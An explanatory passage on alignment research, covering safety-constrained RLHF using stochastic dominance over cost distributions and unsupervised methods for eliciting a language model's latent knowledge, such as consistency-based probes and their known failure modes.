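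A limit on the average cost can still allow rare, very harmful answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, using a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. When each model's costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the new model counts as safer if its cost is no higher than the reference model's at any position, so a safer answer at one position can't make up for a more harmful one at another.

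This is a strong condition, but it is relative to the reference model. If half of that model's answers are unsafe, half of the new model's may be too.

Training also uses a weaker version of dominance, which adds up the improvements at all positions and requires a minimum total. Positions where the new model is worse count as zero. Suppose the reference model's costs are −2 and 5, and the new model's are −10 and 9. The cost falls by 8 at the first position and rises by 4 at the second, but the rise counts as zero, so the total is 8. The new model can therefore satisfy the constraint even though its second answer is more harmful. The paper notes that a positive total doesn't prove dominance. Its method, RAD, can reduce the problem by giving more weight to the highest costs. In the paper's experiments, RAD gave less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful prompts,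 and was about as helpful.

Other recent methods still rely on the average. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images, and uses a moving average of the cost to adjust λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

### Consistency instead of averages

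Some researchers have tried to find out what a language model "knows" without using labels or known rates. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) took yes-or-no questions and turned each into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the language model's internal activations for these statements. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, its loss is

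(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Across ten sets of questions and six models, the probe's answers were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers.

This is a consistency condition, not an expectation constraint. It applies to each question separately, and the gap is squared, so an error on one question can't offset an error on another. The wrong probe can still satisfy it, as with the reasoning shortcuts in handwritten addition. For example, swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged.

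*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can give a loss of zero. Suppose that half the questions end with the word "banana" and the rest end with "shed". A probe can call the "yes" statement true for every "banana" question and the "no" statement true for every "shed" question. Its probabilities are perfectly consistent but unrelated to the right answers. When the researchers added these two words to texts at random, the probe often learned to detect the word.

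A later method, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025), goes beyond consistency within a pair. It searches for a whole set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the language model can predict from one another. On tasks such as checking answers to maths problems, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. But the method did no better than chance when the labels were meant to reflect an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. It finds a way of labelling that is already natural for the model, which may not be the one people want.
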